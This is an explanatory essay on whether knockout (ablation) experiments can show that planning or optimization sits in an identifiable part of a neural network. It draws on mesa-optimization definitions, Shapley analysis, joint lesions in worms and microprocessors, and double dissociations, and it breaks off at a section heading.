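# Whether knockout evidence can show that optimization is localized in a network

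## What would it mean for a network's optimization to sit in one part?

A knockout experiment removes or disables one part of a system and records what changes. Neurologists have long drawn this kind of inference from brain damage, and geneticists from deleted genes. Researchers who study artificial neural networks usually call the method "ablation". It is easy for them because they can switch off a part, rerun the same input, and switch the part back on.

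Some networks act as though they look ahead, weighing possible moves or plans and choosing one that scores well. People who work on AI safety want to know where that ability comes from, because if it sits in an identifiable part, they might be able to monitor or remove that part. A natural test is a knockout, in which researchers remove a part and check whether the network still plans. Whether a loss of planning shows that the planning happened in the removed part depends on what counts as planning and what counts as a part.

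### Parts, knockouts and patches

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that govern those steps. The values the steps produce on a particular input are the network's activations. The steps are grouped into layers, each working on the results of earlier ones, and a neuron is a single number in a layer's activations. In convolutional networks, which are often used to play board games, a filter slides over the whole board and produces a grid of neurons, one per square, called a channel.

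Most language models use another design, the transformer. Each of its layers has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total passed up through the layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the total after layer i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a(i) comes from attention and m(i) from the MLP. Every later layer takes this total as input, so removing one contribution also changes all the computations downstream.

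A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately. A knockout sets its activity to a value that carries no information about the current input, typically zero or the component's average over many inputs. Activation patching instead swaps in the activity that the same component had on a different input. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, cover both with one formula, the indirect effect of a component z on some measure m of the output:

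IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z₁ is the component's natural value on that input, and z₂ is the value the experimenter forces on it. The choice of z₂ can change the conclusion about a component. In an example from the test that Arora and colleagues use, "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". The measure m is the network's score for "are" minus its score for "is". On "The parents", a knockout sets a neuron to its average value, while a patch sets it to the value it had on "The parent", and each shows how far m falls as a result. The patch is the narrower test because the two inputs differ only in number.

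### Two ideas of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective the system itself represents. Later arguments often use this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm, which behavior alone does not settle. The paper raises the concern that training, which is itself a search through possible weights, might produce a network that runs a second search toward an objective nobody specified. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

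This definition is deliberately narrow. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that it covers only selection, where a system generates candidates and scores them. It leaves out control, where a system steers a single course of events as it unfolds, the usual example being a thermostat. Hubinger and colleagues note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently, which is their main concern.

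The rival definition, from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), is based on where a system ends up. An optimizing system moves toward a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's simplest example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess and repeatedly uses the slope of (guess² − 2)² to move the guess a little way downhill. If something overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would fail or give a wrong answer after that kind of interference.

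The two definitions agree about this program but disagree about other systems. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system under Flint's definition, but it runs no search. A network could also search for ways to reach an objective that it has no power to affect, which would satisfy the internal definition but not the behavioral one.

Steering also comes with a measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and asking what share of them is at least as good as the one the system reached:

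bits of optimization = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calculates that achieving the second best of eight outcomes represents −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits, of optimization. By the same measure, a network that picks the eighth best of 1,024 possible lines of play in a hypothetical game scores −log₂(8/1024), or 7 bits. If a knockout leaves it picking the 256th best, it scores 2 bits, a loss of 5 bits.

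Using that scale to measure knockout damage requires a baseline. Counting all 1,024 lines equally assumes that an unoptimized player would choose at random. The same network would score far fewer bits if the baseline were the lines a decent beginner tends to choose. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem, basically", and also argued against the measure as a whole with an example of two buttons. One button brings about the best possible world and the other delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The measure reflects how small a target the system hit, but not how the system hit it.

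Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, from the outside or the inside. If every path in a maze ends in the same black hole, an observer can't distinguish a mouse that wanders at random from one intent on reaching the hole. A mouse that reliably reaches cheese might be after this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. These problems make it hard to infer a system's unknown goal. They are less damaging for knockout experiments, where the researcher can fix an objective beforehand, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, and measure performance against it. The result then holds only relative to the chosen objective.

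### Optimizing, being needed, being the module

Suppose a network plays well, but plays badly after a researcher knocks out one attention head. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that the network optimizes, that it needs this head to optimize, and that the head is a module that does the optimizing while the rest of the network supplies its inputs and passes on its outputs. These claims require different evidence, and the knockout directly tests only whether the network needs the head.

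Flint's square-root program shows that a part can be necessary for optimization without being an optimizer. The program as a whole optimizes. Deleting the line that computes the slope makes it fail, but so does deleting the line that starts the loop or the one that sets the step size. Nobody would call the step size an optimizer, and even the slope calculation is not one by itself, because the search consists of evaluating, updating and repeating together.

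Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, used his liver to make a similar point, that a quantity can depend on a thing that isn't optimizing it. He considered the proposal that a thing optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the thing were absent or behaved at random, which is effectively a knockout test. By this test, Filan's liver optimizes his bank balance, because without a liver he would be dead and earning nothing. But his liver isn't trying out ways to make him richer. It breaks down toxins and makes proteins, which helps keep him alive to earn money. Filan concluded that a good definition would have to refer to the algorithm a system implements. He had no such definition, and in a later review of the post he wrote that he still knew of none.

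A module can also exist without being necessary. If a network has two complete, interchangeable planners, removing either one might not change how it plays.

Some optimizing systems may have no separate part that does the optimizing. Flint uses "duality" for how far one can separate the thing doing the optimizing from the thing it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic because it can adjust if someone shifts the vase, but any one of many small changes to its internals would stop it from working. A tree grows toward a recognizable form and recovers from losing branches, but it makes no sense to ask which part does the optimizing and which part is optimized. Much of the disagreement about neural networks is over whether they are more like the robot or the tree.

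### The argument over the "optimizer module"

Under the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, a network that implements a search is itself the mesa-optimizer. They warn against taking the term to mean a subsystem or subagent. Still, people on the forums where this was discussed did talk of searching for the optimizer module. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) argue against the picture that phrase suggests, while admitting that they read it uncharitably. They expected networks to contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities mixed in. (A heuristic maps features of the present situation to an action without working out the action's consequences.) They compared this to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, whose instincts come from years of calculation but who is hardly calculating now.

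Their main reason was architectural. Textbook search procedures repeat the same steps many times, but a feed-forward network, in which activity passes once from the first layer to the last, cannot use the same layer twice. To repeat a step, it has to learn another copy of that step in a later layer. A network with n layers therefore has room for perhaps n repetitions, which would probably help less than a good stock of heuristics. They also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a network with an external tree search. Without the search, the network still played strongly, at an Elo rating of 3055, though they wrote that it was not better than the best human players. Hobbhahn and Peigné concede that this leaves open whether the network simulates moves internally.

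They predicted that networks trained on small knapsack problems (choosing what to pack under a weight limit) would not rediscover the standard exact algorithms, and they expected the same for mazes and chess. They also predicted that a general language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search procedure could serve both.

Commenters disputed the architecture argument in their replies. One noted that if a network can pack many functions into the same neurons, it has room for a copy of a search step in every layer. Another cited experiments in which a 12-layer transformer, given only examples in its input, matched a small network trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent, which is hard to explain by simple averaging over similar examples. A third expected something like a general problem-solving circuit that many other parts of the network use, though not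 tree search.

The debate tends to blur messiness with distribution, but they are different properties. A search full of shortcuts and half-steps could sit in three attention heads, and a clean one could span forty layers. Hobbhahn and Peigné have decent grounds for expecting optimization in feed-forward networks to be messy, but the inference from messy to distributed is weaker, and knockouts bear on location. Researchers have since found look-ahead inside networks that play chess and Sokoban, so where it sits is no longer a hypothetical question.

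A network may also use search only some of the time. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* describes mesa-optimizers as systems that use search for part of their inference and rely on learned heuristics for the rest. If so, knocking out the part that searches would do little harm on inputs where heuristics suffice, and averaging over all inputs could hide the harm on the others.

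### Local in which units?

Even with an agreed objective and a clear effect, "localized" has no meaning until someone specifies what counts as a part. For example, a recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so it can repeat a search step without learning it again. The search may then occupy few weights but extend over many time steps. A feed-forward network running the same procedure would need a separate copy of the step for each repetition, each with its own weights in its own layer.

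The idea that a network might spread one concept over many units goes back to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). If a network does this, whether a knockout makes a function look local depends on what is removed. Suppose a network stores a number s, such as an estimate of how promising a move is, by setting each of 100 neurons to s/10, and later layers recover s by adding up the 100 values and dividing by 10. If one neuron is set to zero, the later layers recover 0.99s. An experimenter who tests the neurons one at a time finds a hundred effects of one percent each and reports that the function is distributed. Another experimenter knocks out the direction, meaning the pattern in which all 100 neurons rise and fall together. The recovered value drops to zero, so this experimenter reports that the function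 is local, and both reports are correct.

Arora and colleagues measured how large such a difference can be in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on the choice between singular and plural verbs. They looked for small sets of units that preserve the behavior when every other unit of that kind is set to its average. Sets of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than sets of the MLPs' inner activations, which are one matrix multiplication earlier. With the inner activations and a better way of ranking them, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behavior almost completely, and knocking out those 200 nearly abolished it. They count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, so the size of a set also depends on how many positions it covers.

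Attention heads are a popular compromise because there are few enough of them to test one at a time. But a head can be too coarse a unit. *Beyond Components* (2025) separates directions within a single head that do different jobs, such as tracking which entity is salient and handling the start of a sequence, and knocking out the head removes all of them at once. A head can also be too fine a unit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) selected training examples by their influence on one induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time. The same examples also affected other induction heads, which suggests that several heads share one mechanism.

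Directions can capture a function wherever it lies in the network's activity, but there are infinitely many of them. Mueller and colleagues explain that an experimenter cannot try them all and has to learn the useful ones with an additional tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that redescribes activity as a combination of a few learned features). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that such features are not a unique decomposition of the activity, so two equally careful researchers may identify different parts.

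Whether a function counts as localized depends on the choice of unit. If the unit is the whole network, every function is local. If any direction in activation space can be a unit, a researcher can often fit one to the behavior and then claim that the behavior is located there. A claim of localization is informative only if the researcher names the kind of unit before looking, finds that a small share of those units carries the function, and shows that the rest contribute little that is specific to it.

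## What can single and joint knockouts tell apart?

Suppose a researcher has settled on attention heads as the unit and on a way to score the network's play. Every knockout then comes down to one number, the damage D(S) from removing a set S of heads:

D(S) = (score of the intact network − score with S removed) ÷ score of the intact network

If the scale starts at the level of random play, D is 0 when the knockout changes nothing and 1 when it leaves no skill at all. A single knockout measures D({i}) for one head. A joint knockout removes several heads at once, and comparing it with the single ones gives the interaction between two heads:

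I(i,j) = D({i,j}) − D({i}) − D({j})

The interaction is zero if removing both heads does as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone. It is positive if removing both does more damage than that sum, and negative if it does less.

### Two parts, three arrangements

| System | D({A}) | D({B}) | D({A,B}) | I(A,B) | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
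| Either part enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Each part adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both parts are needed if, say, A proposes moves and B scores them. Either part is enough if A and B are copies of the same planner. Each part contributes half of the performance if they handle different positions that come up equally often.

The joint knockout alone can't separate the three systems, since D({A,B}) is 1 in all three. The single knockouts do separate them, but if both give zero damage, A and B could be spare copies of each other or could have nothing to do with the behavior. Only the joint knockout distinguishes these two possibilities, with a damage of 1 for spare copies and 0 for unrelated parts.

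The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose each knockout halves the remaining performance. Each knockout alone then does damage of 1/2 and the pair does 3/4, so I is −1/4. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each knockout lowers performance by 1 and the pair lowers it by 2, so the interaction is zero. Geneticists usually score how well the organism does rather than how much it has lost, so they use the opposite sign and call an interaction negative when a double deletion is worse than expected.

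The last column of the table holds the usual attempt to sum up a part's importance in one number. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, apply it to knockouts. Start with every part removed, put the parts back one at a time, and note how much performance rises when part i goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all n! possible orders:

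φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

A part's Shapley value is the performance it adds when parts are restored one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Two parts can be restored in two orders. If both parts are needed, only the second one restored raises performance, from 0 to 1. If either part is enough, only the first one does. If each part contributes half, each adds 1/2 in either order. Every part therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2 in all three systems, so these values can't be used to tell the systems apart. They do distinguish these parts from parts that have no effect on performance, whose Shapley value is 0.

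### When no single knockout does anything

In another example, any two of five parts are enough for full performance. Of the 31 possible knockouts, the 25 that remove one, two or three parts leave a working pair, so performance does not change. The other six, which remove four or five parts, destroy the behavior completely. The interaction formula does not help, because every pair of parts has D = 0 and therefore I = 0. Testing every part and every pair would give the same results as testing five parts that play no role in the behavior.

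A minimal effective set is a set of parts whose joint knockout changes the behavior, although knocking out any smaller subset does not. In the five-part system, any four parts form one. Each member of such a set is what *Lost in translation*, discussing causation in the brain, calls an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. Removing one of the four parts alone does not change the behavior, but removing the other three has no effect without it, and removing a different four would also change the behavior.

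Experiments on living animals have found sets of neurons that produce an effect only when destroyed together. Towlson and Barabási's *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) describes a study in which researchers destroyed combinations of chemical-sensing neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Destroying four classes of neuron together made larvae enter a hardy stage normally seen only in harsh conditions, regardless of their actual environment. Destroying smaller subsets of the four did not have that effect.

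The trouble for claims about location is that a row of null single knockouts fits two very different networks. In one, the function sits in a module of five heads, any two of which are enough. In the other, it is spread evenly over all 360 heads, and each contributes 1/360 of the performance, which is too little to notice. Some joint knockouts separate them:

| Heads removed | Damage if five heads carry the function and any two are enough | Damage if 360 heads each add 1/360 |
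|---|---|---|
| Any one head | 0 | 0.3% |
| The five heads | 100% | 1.4% |
| The other 355 heads | 0 | 98.6% |
| A random half of all heads | 100% about one time in five, otherwise 0 | 50% every time |

In a real network, removing the other 355 heads would probably break the whole network, because the module needs inputs and other components to carry out its decisions. The practical test is to knock out the five heads and compare the effect with that of knocking out random sets of five.

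The two networks differ more clearly in their minimal effective sets. If the experimenter can detect a 5% drop, any 18 heads form a minimal effective set in the evenly spread network, while every minimal effective set in the network with the module consists of four of the same five heads. So a researcher who finds a set that works should next try random sets of the same size. If those work too, the result doesn't distinguish the original heads from the others.

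Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, ran a pair of knockouts much like the middle rows of the table. They trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits and ranked the neurons by Shapley value. When training included a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 neurons cut accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing, while removing the other 160 changed nothing, so the function was local to those 40. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 still left accuracy at 50%, and removing the other 160 lowered it only slightly. In that network, the top 40 were nearly sufficient on their own, and the rest provided a partial backup.

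A joint knockout that has an effect still has to be compared with single knockouts. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested models that read both images and text. They showed each model a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what color strawberries usually are. They used activation patching to find the 2.5% to 4.8% of attention heads that most affected whether a model answered from memory or from the picture. Knocking out the heads that promoted answering from memory changed 68% to 96% of the correct answers, depending on the model, to the color in the picture. When the question was about the color in the picture, the knockout changed at most 7.5% of answers, so the damage was largely specific to answering from memory. An effect of that size could come from one head or from many together, so Lietzow and colleagues also knocked out heads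 one at a time.

Null knockout results alone don't show that a function is spread across a network. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) draws that conclusion about Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The test score measured how well the model predicts the effects of disturbing genes. Flattening the attention patterns of the five heads that best matched known gene regulation left the score at 0.704, and flattening those of the top ten left it at 0.703. Other knockouts, including some of whole MLP layers, were also null. The paper calls this distributed redundancy and describes a concentrated signal in any subset of the 324 heads as unlikely. That conclusion is too strong, because if any two of five heads were enough for the task, knocking out ten heads would leave the score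 unchanged as long as the ten included no more than three of those five. The score would also stay the same if attention heads had no role in the task.

### The cost of looking

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical as the combinations get larger. A transformer with 360 attention heads has 64,620 pairs of heads, about 7.7 million triplets and about 49 billion sets of five. At one test per second, the pairs would take 18 hours and the sets of five about 1,550 years. Each test also has to run on enough inputs to give a reliable score.

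Towlson and Barabási tested every pair and triplet of neurons in *C. elegans*, but by calculation and not in living worms. They used a wiring diagram of 279 neurons and 95 muscles to calculate how many muscles could receive independent signals from the neurons that sense touch. The count was 89 with every neuron intact. They then recalculated it after deleting each of the 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triplets. Deleting 5,428 of the pairs reduced the count, but nearly all of those included a neuron whose deletion alone reduced it. Only 57 pairs reduced the count when neither neuron did so alone, or about one in 590 of the pairs in which neither did. Only 46 triplets had an effect that no single neuron or pair in them could explain, or about one in 62,000 of the triplets containing no neuron or pair that reduced the count.

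Some of the triplets come from the same arrangement as the five-part example. Two of the muscles connect to the nervous system through only four neurons. Any two of these neurons can deliver two independent signals, so in the calculation, removing one or two causes no loss, but removing any three does.

These predictions come from a simplified linear model, and the predicted harm is small, since each deleted neuron removes independent control of at most one muscle. The model also rules out in advance any case where a second deletion repairs the damage from the first. But similar joint effects do occur in real worms. Towlson and Barabási cite earlier experiments in which destroying the neuron classes AVA and AVD together left worms unable to move backward, though destroying either class alone did not.

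If useful combinations are this rare, researchers need a way to choose candidates, and one option is to start from the weights. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped heads into communities by how closely the directions each head writes to match the directions later heads read from, without any particular behavior in mind. One community contained all five of the model's induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Knocking out the whole community destroyed 94.7% of the model's copying from context. That figure alone can't show whether the other members of the community matter. Testing that requires knocking out the five induction heads and the other members separately, with random sets of heads as controls.

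### Sampling joint knockouts

Another option is to test a random sample of combinations and average the results. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which estimates each part's Shapley value from joint knockouts. The paper applied the method to a model of the neural circuit that controls swimming in lampreys, and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

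Biologists rarely have data for every combination of knockouts, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the missing results. For five yeast genes involved in repairing DNA after ultraviolet damage, they had data for 21 of the 32 possible combinations. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in *C. elegans*, they had 31 of 256, so most of the data used to calculate those Shapley values are predictions. On combinations held out of the fitting, the predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the yeast data and 65% to 80% in the worm data.

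Kaufman and colleagues also fitted a formula that preserves how the parts combine, which Shapley values average away. In the yeast formula, one term adds 0.2 to performance only if the genes *REV3*, *RAD24* and *RAD18* are all intact. Deleting either *REV3* or *RAD24* loses that 0.2, but deleting both loses it only once, so the interaction between them is −0.2. *RAD18* appears in every term, so the formula predicts no repair without it.

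In a neural network, experimenters can run the joint knockouts themselves. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They first removed every neuron and every connection one at a time. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, but removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did no harm.

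Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection lets neuron 0 take over, and the player freezes while aliens shoot at it. Cutting the input as well keeps neuron 0 quiet, and play recovers. The same thing happens in animals, where a second lesion can reverse the deficit from an earlier one, which neurologists call the Sprague effect. Cutting the self-connection does damage d, cutting the input does none, and cutting both does none, so I = −d. The sign is the same as for two parts that are both needed, but the cause is different. The two cases can be told apart because here the joint knockout does less damage than one of the single knockouts.

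Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron, although removing it from the intact network did not reduce its performance. The two methods measure different things, but Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the single knockouts as biased and the Shapley ranking as closer to the truth. A Shapley value averages a part's effect over networks that have lost anything from no parts to nearly all of them, and its effect in a heavily damaged network may have little to do with its role in the intact one.

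Dixit and colleagues scaled the sampling method to all 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B, where an expert is one of eight alternative MLPs in a layer. They ranked the experts on arithmetic, then tested the model on school math problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

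Sampling can still miss a redundant module. In the five-part system, a part raises performance only if it is added second, which happens in one order out of five, so 1,000 random orders are plenty. Now suppose the module also relies on 20 other parts that are all essential, such as those that read the board. A member of the module then raises performance only if it is added after all 20 and exactly one other member, which happens in one order out of 12,650. A sample of 1,000 orders would more likely than not contain no such case for any of the five members, and the 20 essential parts would get nearly all the credit. The exact Shapley values would also give those parts nearly all the credit, with the whole module receiving about 0.04% of the total.

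### Is there a cleverer search?

Many methods for finding circuits test parts one at a time, not in combination, and discard each part that the behavior can do without. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network where this misses a smaller circuit. One part delivers the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the behavior, so a search that tries one removal at a time reports a circuit of three parts. Removing both of the canceling parts together would have left a working circuit of one part.

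Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search reaches a circuit with no removable subset if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The Space Invaders network violates that condition because it plays normally with both connections cut but freezes when the input is put back.

Where the condition holds, a knockout stops the behavior if and only if it removes at least one part from every circuit, meaning every set of parts that could produce the behavior alone. In the five-part system, any of the ten pairs could produce the behavior, so a knockout must remove four parts to stop it. Hadad and colleagues use this link between circuits and knockouts to work out how small a circuit could be. In their experiments on small image classifiers, they searched for knockouts of up to three parts that break the behavior, a search that would find none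 in the five-part system.

No shortcut is likely to work in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes a network's output on a given input is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers and for small u, and they also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation, under standard assumptions. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the output is hard in the same way. It is easy to find a circuit that contains at least one indispensable neuron, but the circuit may also contain many superfluous ones. They argue that popular one-at-a-time methods are well suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain parts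 that do nothing.

These proofs address the worst case for multilayer perceptrons. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Knockout testing is easier for someone who already suspects a particular set of parts. Adolfi and colleagues show that the computing time needed to check whether any knockout within that set changes the output depends mainly on the size of the set, even in a huge network. Ten suspected heads can be knocked out in 1,023 different combinations, which would take 17 minutes to test at one per second. With twenty heads, there are about a million combinations, which would take 12 days.

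## When a knockout destroys the behavior, was the removed part doing the optimizing?

Suppose that removing four attention heads together takes a network from strong play to random play. Like Filan's liver, those heads may be necessary without doing any optimizing. The random play may even come from how the remaining parts behave without them.

If removing a part makes a radio howl, it doesn't follow that the part was a howl suppressor. The psychologist Richard Gregory used this example in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, to explain an argument about brain damage he had been making since at least 1961. Removing a part leaves "a modified total system", in which every remaining part has new surroundings and may work differently. The howl comes from those remaining parts. Gregory accepted that, very broadly, vision and memory have their own places in the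 brain, but he objected to working out what each place does by removing it.

Sometimes the removed part is a suppressor, as neuron 0's connection to itself was in the Space Invaders network. But the player's freezing would not have shown this without the evidence from the wiring and the second cut.

### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers already understood completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari game console, and had it start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the processor still drew the game's first frame.

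Of these lesions, 1,565 made no difference to any game and 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

A neurologist who found the 186 transistors might conclude that they are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that reading grossly misleading. A transistor helps with an elementary operation, such as adding two binary digits, which any program might use. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in its program, which is stored on the game cartridge, outside the processor. A lesion that stops only Donkey Kong has presumably disabled an operation that the other two games didn't need before their first frame.

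The 1,560 transistors that every game needed are no more revealing. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and passes numbers between its registers (small internal stores) and a unit that does arithmetic. A list of essential transistors mixes those stages together and doesn't show that they exist.

Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Neural network researchers can approximate this by choosing inputs that require one kind of computation, but they need to know in advance which inputs require planning.

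### Six bits, whichever part goes

Measuring the damage in bits of optimization doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent, like the network in the earlier example, picks the eighth best of 1,024 lines of play and so scores 7 bits. An input stage reads the position, then a planner compares the lines and chooses one, and then an output stage carries out the choice.

With the planner disabled, the agent plays at random. The median random choice, the 512th best line, scores −log₂(512/1024), or 1 bit, so the knockout lowers the score by 6 bits. Disabling the input stage also lowers it by 6 bits, because the planner no longer has a position to work on, and so does disabling the output stage, because the planner's choice never reaches the board. Removing any two parts, or all three, still lowers the score by 6 bits, so no combination of knockouts scored this way distinguishes the planner from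 the other two parts.

What the agent does after the knockout can be more informative than how much its score drops. Suppose the real position is A, but the experimenter makes the input stage report a different position, B, with the same lines available. The planner picks the eighth-best line for B. That choice scores 7 bits against B but typically only about 1 bit against A. An agent with a broken planner scores about 1 bit against either position. So a corrupted input can leave the optimization intact but applied to the wrong position, and scoring the agent only against A would not reveal this.

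### The double dissociation and its limits

Neuropsychologists usually try to learn more from a lesion by comparing two abilities. Finding that a lesion harms one ability and spares another does not show that the damaged part serves only the first. As Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but have trouble running, because both use the knee but running demands more of it.

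A double dissociation needs two lesions, one that harms ability A but spares B, and another that does the reverse. Differences in difficulty can't explain both results, since A would have to be both harder and easier than B. Many researchers therefore treat a double dissociation as the best initial evidence for separate modules. They often count lesions that harm both abilities, provided that each harms one much more than the other.

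The inference rests on a view of the mind that *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes, in which the mind consists of discrete components, each with its own function, and damage can affect one without affecting the others. But a knockout experiment is supposed to test whether a neural network has such components.

The microprocessor is an example of how the inference can fail. Removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong, and removing another stops only Space Invaders. This is a perfect double dissociation between the two games, yet the chip has no module for either.

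*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports a similar result in a neural network that reads words. The network came from *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), which modeled a reading disorder in which people may read "river" as "ocean" and do better with concrete words than with abstract ones. In the network, units for letters feed a set of intermediate units, which feed units for features of a word's meaning. The meaning units also exchange activity with "clean-up" units, which pull a roughly correct pattern toward the exact meaning of a known word.

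Plaut damaged connections at random. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage between the letters and the intermediate units mostly impaired abstract words, and damage between the meaning units and the clean-up units mostly impaired concrete words. But damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections it hit. Two copies of the network damaged in the same pathway could therefore look like two patients with opposite disorders, even though neither had a separate part for abstract words.

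The pathways might still count as modules, so Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler design. They connected 51 letter units directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and cut between 10% and 80% of the connections in one of the two sets. Cutting the letter-to-meaning connections usually did more harm to abstract words, but at every level of damage some of the 100 networks did worse on concrete ones. When they cut the connections among the meaning units, the only deficit was worse performance on concrete words than on abstract ones.

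Malharin and colleagues count one case of each kind as enough for a double dissociation because neuropsychologists have often argued from single patients. This criterion is easy to meet. If 100 random lesions scatter around the line of equal damage, some will fall on each side of it. Their result is therefore a good reason to distrust an argument built on two chosen cases, but a much weaker reason to distrust averages over many lesions. Those averages did differ between the two sets of connections, which Malharin and colleagues themselves take as a sign of partial division of labor.

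Nick Chater similarly concluded that a double dissociation can't reliably reveal cognitive structure as a matter of abstract principle, so researchers need to weigh each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

### Search against heuristics

The analogous experiment on a game-playing network would compare positions that require search with positions where a heuristic is enough. In a search position, the move that looks best at first fails a few moves later, and the network has to work out the consequences to avoid it. In a heuristic position, the move that looks best at first is the right one. The researcher would then look for one set of components, X, whose knockout ruins play only in the search positions, and another set, Y, whose knockout ruins play only in the heuristic positions.

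The intact network should solve both kinds of position equally often and by similar margins. Otherwise the search positions may be ones it only barely solves, so almost any damage would affect them first. Knocking out random sets of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from general fragility. Plaut's result is also a reason to choose X and Y before the final test, and to average over many positions and several separately trained networks.

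Even a network with a separate search module might not show the full double dissociation. Search usually has to judge the position at the end of each line, and the network may use its ordinary heuristics for that. Knocking out Y would then damage both kinds of play. So the lack of a double dissociation is only weak evidence against a separate search module.

A successful double dissociation could also occur because X only carries information about distant pieces, which happens to matter more in the search positions. The type of mistake the network makes can help distinguish this from search. Suppose capturing the queen allows checkmate two moves later. If X did the searching and the heuristics survive its removal, the network should now capture the queen. If X supplied information about the board, the network's mistakes should be more scattered. Repeatedly choosing the tempting capture is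 therefore better evidence that X did the searching than a drop in the score, although the network would make the same mistake if X only passed on the result of a search done elsewhere.

### What goes in place of the missing part

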